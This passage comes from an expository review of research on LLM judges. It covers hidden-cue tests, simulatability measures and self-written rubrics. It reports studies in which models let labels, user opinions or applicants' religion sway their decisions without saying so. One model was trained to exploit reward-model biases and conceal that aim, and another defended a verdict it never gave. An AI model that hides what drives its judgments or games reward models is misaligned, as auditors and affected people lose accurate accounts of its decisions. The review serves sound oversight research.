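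These figures show that models can sometimes name what they have learned without a list to choose from, but they probably overstate how well a judge would do, because the grading was lenient. For a model that gives very long answers, the grading instructions counted "I have issues with response length" as correct, even though it doesn't say whether the answers are too long or too short. An auditor would need to know whether a judge prefers long or short answers.

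Most of the behaviors were also recent additions. The adapter revealed a behavior in only 8% to 10% of answers when it was already in the model the team started from, compared with 22% to 26% when the team added the same behavior afterward. A judge's ordinary preferences are more like the behaviors that were already there. The adapter also tended to attribute behaviors from its own training examples to models that did not have them, so an auditor would have to check every criterion it named against the judge's verdicts.

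Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of 52 known behaviors, compared with 2 without the adapter. It had been trained directly on 15 of the 16 and had developed the other by generalizing. It never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, which was the purpose of all the behaviors. A judge trained similarly might correctly list many of the features it favors without giving the reason it favors them.

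## Testing a judge's written reasons by changing what it sees

Plunkett and colleagues could check what their models reported about Macbeth because they had chosen his weights. Nobody knows the true weights behind an ordinary judge's verdicts, but researchers can still test the reasons it writes by changing its prompt and asking again. In one type of test, they add a label that should make no difference, such as a date, and check whether the verdict changes and whether the written reason mentions the label. In another, they alter the question and check whether an observer who has read the model's explanation can predict its new answer better than one who hasn't. The results seem to conflict, because judges rarely mention labels that change their verdicts, but models' explanations help observers predict their choices.

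### Labels that should not matter

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hidden-cue test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they put biasing features into prompts, such as a suggested answer attributed to an authority figure. Models tended to follow these cues without mentioning them in their step-by-step reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

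*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the method to judges. It used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written on Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason. The researchers added a one-sentence label to each text, giving an invented date (1950 or 2025) or source (human, human expert, language model or unknown). They then swapped the two labels and asked the models again.

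They report two measures. The verdict shift rate is meant to be the proportion of verdicts that change after the swap. The cue acknowledgment rate is the proportion of written reasons that mention the label as a reason for the verdict. GPT-4o's choices on ELI5 illustrate both measures.

| Labels | Pairs in which GPT-4o chose the first answer |
|---|---|
| First answer from 2025, second from 1950 | 72 of 100 |
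| First answer from 1950, second from 2025 | 42 of 100 |

The reported shift rate is the difference, 30 percentage points. This is a net figure, so changes in favor of the older label cancel out changes in favor of the newer one. The rate would be the same if 30 verdicts changed, all in favor of the newer label, or if 50 changed, 40 in favor of the newer label and 10 in favor of the older one. The net figure is a good measure of a consistent preference, but it can underestimate how often a label affects the verdict. The acknowledgment rate is the share of reasons that cite the date. GPT-4o cited it in none of its 200 reasons, so its rate was zero.

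The acknowledgment rate was also zero for every other label, for both judges and both types of text. GPT-4o preferred newer texts by 16 points on the stories, and Gemini preferred them by 16 points on ELI5 and 4 on the stories. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when its label named an expert and the other's source was unknown, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. The judges justified their choices by citing qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

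### Six judges and six kinds of label

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows their short-story results for two of the labels with the largest effects.

| Judge | Shift toward newer story (points) | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift toward educated author (points) | Reasons mentioning education |
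|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Two of the judges mentioned the labels more often on ELI5. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons and the author's education in 76%, while Gemma-3-27B mentioned them in 46% and 58%. Both still favored the newer answer by more than 30 points, so mentioning the date didn't stop it from influencing them. Qwen3-235B also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on ELI5, although swapping that label shifted its choices by only 3 points. A judge may mention a label simply because it is in the prompt, so a high acknowledgment rate is not a reliable sign that its reasons are honest.

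Another reason intermediate acknowledgment rates are hard to interpret is that they cover all of a judge's reasons, including those for verdicts that the label did not change. A rate of 46% therefore does not show how often the judge disclosed the label's influence when there was one. A rate of zero is clearer, because it means the judge didn't mention the label even when it changed the verdict.

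These judges are old by late-2026 standards. Each condition has only 100 pairs and neither paper gives confidence intervals, so shifts of a few points may be chance. The two papers report identical recency results for GPT-4o, so the later one doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. The small, inconsistent shifts for gender are weak evidence that judges ignore it, since changes in opposite directions would cancel out. But shifts of 65 or 74 points are too large to be chance, and few of the reasons given for them mentioned the label.

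Some of these labels arguably should matter. If a judge can't check a claim about molecular biology, an expert's authorship is real evidence, and a careful human grader might give it some weight. This could excuse part of the shift on ELI5, though it is much less convincing for short stories. It doesn't excuse the judge's failure to mention the label, since a grader who sensibly relied on an author's expertise would have no reason to leave that out.

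### Reasons before and after the verdict

Both studies asked for the choice first, so the written reason could not have affected it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that having the judge consider its criteria before choosing can make matters worse. They had five small open models compare pairs of summaries, then padded one summary in each pair with redundant text.

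| Procedure | Shift toward the padded summary (points) | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief explanation | 4 to 11 | 30% to 55% |
| Four criteria considered before the verdict | 9 to 14 | 48% to 70% |
| Notes with quotations fixed before scoring | 0 to 2 | 15% to 26% |

The criteria were accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. A judge looking for completeness can easily mistake padding for detail, so a list of sensible criteria may give it more ways to justify a preference for length. In the last procedure, the judge had to write notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, then score the summaries only from those notes, which left less room to invent a justification afterward. The percentages are approximate because Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and used a program that compares the meanings of texts to decide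 whether an explanation echoed the padding.

Reasoning models write text, often called thinking, before their final answer. Young tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with the six types of hint that Yanda Chen and colleagues had used. When a hint changed the answer, the models' average acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the thinking but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases. The model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking in 55.4% of them and did not acknowledge it at all in 11.8%, so the final answer left out the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases.

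Final answers are usually short, so a model that leaves out a hint isn't necessarily concealing it. But a judge's brief reason for its verdict resembles a final answer, so auditors should also read the thinking behind it when they can. These percentages also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young cites his earlier work, in which three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

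The newest of these tests uses a stricter definition. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied 15 open models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions instead of judging answers. Each prompt contained evidence of someone's preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook. A model might mention this outlook once and then argue for it throughout without ever stating that it was tailoring its answer. The researchers therefore counted only reasoning that stated the decision to tailor, and calculated the rate of unverbalized adoption:

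unverbalized adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the preference, and its reasoning omits the decision in 40% of those cases, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Across the 15 models, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how the prompt presented it. Every model stated its decision less often when the information came from a tool, such as a search of old emails, than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated their decisions less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a browsing history, than when they read a summary of it. A judge that looks up background on an answer's author would be in the same position, so its reasoning might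 be a less reliable guide than tests with labels in the prompt suggest.

### Whether silence is a false statement

A judge that doesn't mention a label has not denied being influenced by it. Both studies by Marioriyad and colleagues prompt the judge for "a brief explanation of why this response is better," which concerns the answer rather than the judge. A reply that praised the answer's clarity and left out the date could therefore be true but incomplete.

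This defense is fair for any single reason, but much weaker when the verdict changed after the swap. Suppose a judge writes that one answer is better because it is more complete, and after the swap writes that the other is better for the same reason. Neither answer has changed, so one of these statements must be false. If the judge cites completeness the first time and clarity the second, both statements may be true, but neither quality can explain why the verdict changed. Researchers would learn more from comparing the two reasons for each changed verdict than from counting how many reasons mention the label.

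In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) describe two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing high debt relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same level of debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. That figure includes any use of religion in the justification, even a remark that it was not a factor, but excludes mere repetition of the application.

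Models may leave some cues out of their reasoning because nobody asks about them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, told Qwen3-235B that another model would read its reasoning and try to predict its answer without the cue. Its reasoning then became more informative, so the model could to some extent tell when a cue had decided its answer. But asking does not always help. Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute relevant information to its source. This narrowed the gap in openness between tools and user messages in seven of the 15 models, but in some cases only because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

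### Predicting a model from its explanation

Hidden-cue tests work only if the model follows the cue. Mayne and colleagues note that newer Claude models often ignore the traditional hints, and that Anthropic retired this type of test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models in Gema's study followed their cues about half the time, so the method still works with some cues and some models. But if a model ignores a cue, such as a suggestion from a Stanford professor, the test can't detect whether it explains its decisions badly.

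Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do, a property called simulatability. In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees this decision and a description of another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It predicts the first model's decision about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

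gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors are right about 80 of 100 new patients without the explanations and 86 with them. They make 6 fewer mistakes out of 20, so the gain is 30%. Dividing by the number of mistakes made without explanations makes comparisons between models fairer, because an explanation can add little if the model's behavior is already easy to predict. A negative gain means the explanations misled predictors on average.

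The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using five predictors and 7,000 pairs of inputs about health, business and moral dilemmas. All the pairs except the dilemmas came from real datasets, so most of the altered cases were realistic. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues call such explanations faithful, but the test measures only whether they are accurate enough to support predictions.

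The average gain ranged from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for predicting diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. For the larger models, about 6% to 9% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

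Some mistakes are unavoidable because a model can give different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated the effect of this randomness for two models by asking them the same questions many times. An observer who knew each model's most likely answers would have achieved a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

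### A model's own explanation and someone else's

Explanations might help predictors just by drawing attention to the relevant facts. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They compared the gains for the three best models in each family.

| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
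|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and none of the confidence intervals included zero. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access. However, the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the same gain, although those models were given only the input and the answer. An outsider with ordinary knowledge of medicine or business could therefore have supplied most of what made the explanations useful.

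The small remaining advantage has several possible causes. A reasoning model can draw on its own thinking when it explains itself, but this can't explain the advantage of the Gemma models, which don't reason at length first. Mayne and colleagues also suggest that models may have learned facts about themselves during training. Because they compared each model only with models from other families, the advantage may also come from similarity rather than self-knowledge. Song and colleagues raised the same concern about self-prediction.

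Human observers seem to benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Models wrote some of the alterations, and others followed a scheme based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles that speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. For example, the researchers replaced "all" with "some", substituted a related word, or added background information.

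With GPT-4's explanations, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Added background produced the largest gain in accuracy, 6 points, while questions altered by models produced almost none. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant abandoned a correct prediction and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

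Language models making the same kind of predictions improved much more, by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to guess, so some of this improvement may come from guessing more often. A large gain for model predictors also may not mean a human auditor would benefit. Hong and Roth don't claim the explanations are faithful. Their result suggests that reading explanations can make people much more confident without making them much more accurate.

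### Training for predictive explanations

Models can also be trained for simulatability. Hase and Potts insert a cue into a question, such as a professor's opinion, and run the model with and without it. A second model reads the reasoning from the cued version and predicts the answer to the uncued one. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state whether the cue made a difference. Training then makes rewrites that lead to correct predictions more likely and the original, misleading reasoning less likely. The method also penalizes a model for claiming to have followed a cue that had no effect.

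The second model detected 87% of influenced answers on a set of logical inference questions, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. One example concerned whether a woman had done wrong by eating her husband's last donut. The user thought she had not, and gpt-oss-120b agreed. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the user's opinion but not that it had affected the answer. After training, the model first argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and still gave the user's preferred answer. A judge trained in this way might openly cite a date label and still favor newer answers, which would help a developer find the bias but would not remove it.

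The low rate of false alarms shows that the model had not simply learned to report a cue's influence whenever it saw one. But training may have changed how the model answers. In the donut example, the trained model worked out its own view in writing before overriding it, so its report of the cue's influence could be part of a new way of reaching the answer rather than a description of the old one.

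The improvement was also narrow. It was only about 2 percentage points for more general alterations, such as asking the same question about a different mineral. A score combining detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for persuasive cues, which argued for an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one. Training on either cues or general alterations did not improve explanations of the other. A judge trained to disclose the influence of author labels might therefore still fail to mention the influence of length.

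### How an explanation can predict most choices and hide a bias

The two kinds of result are compatible because an influence can decide only a few of the verdicts. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers. In 900 pairs, one answer is more correct and the judge chooses it. In the other 100, the answers are equally correct and the judge chooses the one with the newer date. It always writes that it chose the more correct answer. An observer who believes this will predict all of the first 900 verdicts correctly and guess about 50 of the other 100, so she will be right 95% of the time. If her accuracy without the explanations was 70%, the normalized gain is 25/30, or 83%. But swapping the dates would change 100 verdicts, and none of the reasons would mention a date.

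The loan decisions are a real example of this. A net difference of 3.7 points in approvals would barely affect how well an observer predicted Claude's decisions overall, but it could matter a lot to a rejected applicant. A small bias can also matter when a judge supplies rewards. If a chatbot gives more correct answers as it trains, the judge will see more pairs in which both answers are correct, and whatever it uses to break ties will determine more of the rewards.

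Each type of test can also miss influences. A prediction test can reveal an influence only if it differs between the original and altered inputs. If every answer in a test set has the same date, for example, the judge's preference for newer answers won't cause any wrong predictions. A hidden-cue test can find only the cues someone thinks to try. Arcuschin and colleagues reduce this problem by having a language model read a sample of inputs and propose influences, then testing each one automatically. They found, for example, that QwQ-32B favored job applicants with better Spanish by 4 points but seldom cited this as a reason. An auditor could use the same approach to look for influences on a judge, then use a prediction test to see how well the judge's reasons account for the rest of its choices.

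### Prediction without grounding

An explanation can predict a model's decisions without being based on how the model makes them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used a simpler test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They asked a model to make a small edit to an input, such as a résumé, that would reverse its decision, and then gave it the edited version in a new conversation. If the decision reversed, they called the explanation faithful, meaning only that it was consistent with the model's behavior. Results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. They note that a model could pass without any knowledge of itself if it imitated people well enough both when deciding and when explaining.

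The same is true of simulatability. If a model diagnoses heart disease much as a doctor would, a textbook explanation will predict its decisions well, whether or not the model consulted anything about its own processing. Most of the gain remained when explanations written by a different model were substituted, so the concern is practical as well as theoretical. Such an explanation may be good enough for an auditor who wants to know how a judge will treat ordinary answers, but it would be least reliable for a judge with an unusual preference.

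A researcher could make the comparison more revealing by fine-tuning the judge to favor an unexpected quality, such as answers that end with a question, and then asking both the judge and an outside model to explain the judge's verdicts. The outside model would probably cite clarity or correctness, and its explanations would predict the verdicts badly. If the judge's own explanations predicted them well, they would have to contain information that common sense doesn't supply. The researcher would still need to rule out causal bypassing, as in any experiment that trains a preference into a model.

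## What a self-written rubric describes

Each explanation in these prediction tests concerned a single decision. A rubric covers every answer to a question, or every question of a certain type, and a model can write one before it has judged anything. That makes rubrics useful to auditors but also ambiguous, because a rubric can describe either what should count in a good answer or what did count when the judge gave its verdicts, and the two can differ.

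### What should count and what did count

The pasta judge's rubric gave accuracy the largest weight and length no credit. That is a reasonable standard for grading explanations of boiling water, but it misdescribes a judge that prefers padded answers. Similarly, a teacher may know that neat handwriting shouldn't affect a grade and still give neat essays higher grades.

Most prompts for rubrics are requests for a standard that answers should meet. Siro and colleagues described a task and asked for evaluation criteria, so a model that replied with sensible criteria followed its instructions without claiming to judge by those criteria. An auditor who wants a description of how the model judges has to ask for one, for example by asking what usually decides its choices between answers to that task. The model may still reply with a standard, because its training data probably contains many more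 marking schemes than candid accounts of how graders go wrong.

A rubric can accurately describe how a model judges even if it is a poor standard. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model stating that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy because the model would refuse a historian's question about the Blitz and might help someone planning a poisoning. But if the statement is true, a safety team can use it to predict when the model will refuse too much or too little. Likewise, an auditor of the pasta judge needs to know "I usually choose the longer answer", even though it is a bad rule for grading.

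### When the model writes the rubric

What a rubric can show about a model's preferences depends partly on what the model has read by the time it writes the rubric.

| What the model has read | What the rubric could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | The standards it associates with such questions | It may judge real answers differently |
| The question and both answers, before a verdict | Which differences it notices, and perhaps which answer it already favors | It may choose criteria to suit its favorite |
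| The question, both answers and its own verdict | What it offers as the reason for that verdict | It can write reasons for either choice |

A model that has read only the question can't tailor its criteria to a favorite answer. It also can't list problems it would notice only after reading the answers. For example, few graders would think in advance to check whether an explanation of boiling water includes bad advice about the flame.

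After reading both answers, the model may already favor one before it writes its criteria. If it favors the long pasta answer, it might include a criterion for explaining air pressure in detail, which only that answer does. A researcher could learn more from which answer scores higher on the criteria than from the criteria's names. However, she couldn't be sure the preference came first, because the model may have come to favor the long answer while writing the criteria.

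A model asked to explain a verdict it has already given can read what it chose and defend that choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a small test of this on DeepSeek-V3. The model chose between two answers and explained its choice. The researchers then replied as if it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. The model noticed the switch in 99 of 100 cases, which required only rereading the conversation. In one case, however, it had called an answer "unhelpful and repetitive" and then praised the same answer as focused, clear and relevant. One case can't show how often judges invent their reasons, but it shows that a model can fluently defend a choice it did not make.

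### RubricBench

Zhang and colleagues tested rubrics that judges write from the question alone. Their benchmark, RubricBench, has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, covering chat, coding, science, safety and following instructions. They kept pairs that were likely to mislead a judge. In some, the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, or had neater formatting or a more confident tone. Human experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no checks for each question without seeing the answers.

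Each judge compared the answers without a rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often the judge chose the answer people preferred; guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Unaided | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
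| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Self-written rubrics improved every judge's accuracy, but human rubrics improved it by a further 22 to 28 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judges can apply good criteria but struggle to think of them. Spending more computation on self-written rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it used 32 self-written rubrics per question instead of 4. Adding human criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two and 85.3% with eight.

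DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 19 points when it used its own rubric, so at least 19% of its verdicts must have changed, or about 218 of the 1,147. Either the rubric did not describe how DeepSeek had been choosing, or DeepSeek applied the same criteria more carefully once it had written them down. The second explanation is plausible because the unaided judges gave their verdicts without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.1's net rise was only 3.1 points, so the rubric could have changed about 3% of its verdicts or many more.

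Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the human list. The team calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is a suitable term in a study of good standards, but a model may in fact judge by a criterion that is missing from the human list.

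In one of their examples, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires an answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favors an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks. This standard is bad because it rewards a made-up figure. But if the model also prefers answers with a definite number when it has no rubric, its rubric describes its preferences well. The benchmark scores can't show whether it does, because they compare verdicts with human preferences and don't compare the model's rubrics with the choices it makes without them.

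### Rubrics for whole tasks

Siro and colleagues asked models to write rubrics for whole tasks, such as summarizing biomedical articles or continuing a conversation. They used their framework, GER-Eval, to test GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three open models on four datasets with human scores. Some prompts only described the task, while others also included sample inputs, either alone or with a good and a bad output. The models usually wrote five to eight criteria.

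Many of these resembled the criteria in the human rubrics. With only the task description, the average share that matched a human criterion ranged from 67% for Qwen2.5 to 92% for Mixtral. This is much higher than in RubricBench, probably because a general criterion such as coherence is easier to guess than a check that suits one particular question. A criterion that is easy to guess also reveals little about any one model. If five models and a group of researchers all write "coherence", an auditor can't tell how much weight any of the models gives it when judging.

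Each model then scored outputs with its own rubric, both with and without example scores in the prompt. Across the five models and four datasets, scores from the two prompts agreed 69% of the time on average with self-written rubrics and 71% with human rubrics, with average correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 respectively. Siro and colleagues conclude that models understand their own criteria better than human ones, but these figures don't clearly support that, since the models were about equally consistent with both kinds of rubric.

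Siro and colleagues also gave rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to the other models. Models using the same rubric generally gave similar scores to conversations, but their scores for biomedical summaries were almost unrelated. For accuracy, as defined in Llama's rubric, the correlation between Llama's scores and GPT-4o's was −0.08. Reading that definition would therefore give an auditor little idea which summaries Llama would rate as accurate.

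### Rubrics written with both answers in view

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, let the model read both answers before it wrote a rubric. They tested two small open models, Tulu 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. The original version of each model wrote the rubrics, and a version with extra training in judging gave the verdicts, so the rubric writer and the judge were closely related but not identical. The prompt asked for the best way to tell the two answers apart, but every criterion had to fall under helpfulness, completeness, safety or following instructions. A model that preferred long answers could not list length as a criterion, but it could express that preference as a criterion about completeness.

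To measure the effect of a rubric, they compared the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer with and without it:

Δ = P(correct answer | question, answers, rubric) − P(correct answer | question, answers)

The correct answer is the one marked as better in the dataset. If a judge gives this answer a probability of 0.6 without a rubric and 0.7 with one, Δ is 0.1. For both models, most values of Δ were close to zero, so a typical rubric barely changed the probability the judge gave to the correct answer.

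A value near zero could mean that the rubric matched the way the judge was already choosing, that the judge ignored it, or that it was too vague to favor either answer. To test whether the judges were ignoring rubrics, Kawabata and Sugawara collected five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them. They then compared good and bad rubrics on 300 pairs that had at least one of each.

| Rubric in the prompt | Accuracy of Tulu 3 judge | Accuracy of Qwen3 judge |
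|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The judges clearly responded to rubrics. However, GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one, so a rubric could be rated "good" partly because it pointed to the right answer. The improvement therefore doesn't show that sound criteria are enough to make a judge more accurate. Vagueness probably explains many of the values near zero. When Kawabata and Sugawara examined 80 of Qwen3's rubrics by hand, they found that 27 relied on abstract questions such as "Is it accurate?"

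The same model wrote both the good and the bad rubrics after reading the same question and answers. Switching from good to bad rubrics lowered the Qwen3 judge's accuracy by about 25 points, so on at least a quarter of these pairs, the model's rubrics led to opposite verdicts. If the model had a settled preference between the two answers, at most one of those rubrics could describe it. These 300 pairs were unusual in having both kinds of rubric, so the problem may be rarer elsewhere. An auditor can check for it by asking the model for several rubrics and seeing whether they favor the same answer.

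Kawabata and Sugawara's solution is to train the model to write helpful rubrics and the judge to reject misleading ones. They label a rubric helpful if the judge chooses the correct answer when using it and is more confident than without it. Across four benchmarks, this training raised the Qwen3 judge's average accuracy from 74.7% to 78.5%, while untrained self-written rubrics raised it only to 75.6%. The training should make rubrics better at leading judges to the answers people prefer. But it doesn't reward the model for describing its own preferences more accurately, and it could even teach a model with unusual preferences to write rubrics that hide them.

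### Criteria that separate close answers

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that self-written rubrics are weak because models tend to describe good answers in general, with criteria such as clarity and completeness. Two strong answers may both meet these criteria, so the rubric can't separate them. Human rubrics more often include the specific point that makes one answer better than the other, such as whether it contains a necessary safety warning.

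One method builds a bank of criteria by asking a model what separates the better answer from the worse one in thousands of labeled pairs. It learns a weight for each criterion and selects six for each new question. On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% with these criteria, compared with 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human-written ones. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when the six criteria had equal weights instead of the learned ones.

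Sun and colleagues also tested self-written rubrics on five judges, with less encouraging results than those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Judge | Unaided | Self-written rubric | Change (points) | Criteria from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 64.4% | +7.9 | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 59.0% | +3.8 | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3% | 53.9% | −1.4 | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1% | 51.8% | −4.3 | 80.3% |
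| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7% | 57.6% | −6.1 | 82.4% |

Self-written rubrics raised accuracy for two judges and lowered it for three, and the average barely changed, from 57.4% without them to 57.3% with them. The results for GPT-4o-mini contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that its own rubrics raised its accuracy from 40.2% to 46.7% on the same benchmark. The two teams' results differ most on its accuracy without a rubric, so they may have asked for those verdicts in different ways. Whether a model's own rubric helps it evidently depends on details of the set-up that are unrelated to how accurately the model can state its own criteria.

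On three broader benchmarks, whose pairs were not chosen to mislead judges in this way, GPT-OSS-120B's average accuracy fell from 87.0% to 78.5% when it used its own rubrics. Its unaided verdicts apparently drew on differences between answers that its rubrics left out. Alternatively, the rubrics may have named the right criteria, and the model may have lost information by scoring them separately. In either case, an auditor who read only the rubrics would have underestimated how well the model judges without them.

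### Agreement with people is a different measure

The accuracy figures for RubricBench, *C2* and *Support Vector Rubrics* all measure agreement with dataset labels, which mostly record what people preferred. This is the right measure for a developer who wants good verdicts, but it can badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a rubric describes the criteria the judge uses.

Suppose people prefer the short answer in all 100 pairs, while an unaided judge chooses the short answer in 30 and the long one in 70. A separate reader then judges the same pairs using each of two rubrics. The reader always chooses the long answer with the rubric that favors detail and the short answer with the one that favors correctness.

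| Rubric | Agreement with people | Agreement with the judge's unaided verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors detail | 0% | 70% |
| Favors correctness | 100% | 30% |

A rubric that scores zero on a benchmark can describe the judge better than one that scores well. Something similar must be true of DeepSeek on RubricBench. Its unaided verdicts agreed with people on 38.8% of the pairs, so a rubric that always led a reader to the human choice would match only 38.8% of DeepSeek's verdicts, fewer than a coin toss would match on average.

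A rubric's score is therefore not evidence of whether a model has stated its own preferences correctly. Even two rubrics with the same score can rely on quite different criteria. The bank's criteria and the human rubrics were almost equally accurate on RubricBench, but on 307 of the 1,147 pairs, more than a quarter of the benchmark, only one of the two led to the right answer.

### How a rubric changes the judging

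A researcher can't test whether a self-written rubric describes a judge's earlier verdicts by giving the rubric back to the judge and seeing whether new verdicts follow it. The rubric is then part of the prompt and acts as an instruction. If the pasta judge starts choosing correct answers after reading that correctness matters most, this shows only that it can follow a rubric.

Cao and colleagues measured how a rubric affects a judge's priorities, although their judges did not write the rubrics. They fitted attribute weights to the preferences recorded in each dataset, and the rubric named the six attributes with the largest weights. They compared the dataset's weights with those fitted to each judge before and after it received the rubric. Their measure, weight alignment, is the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, scaled so that proportional weights score 100.

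| Judge | Accuracy, unaided | Accuracy with rubric | Alignment, unaided | Alignment with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 58.89 | 54.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 60.46 | 74.26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 51.21 | 71.53 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 69.89 | 71.87 |

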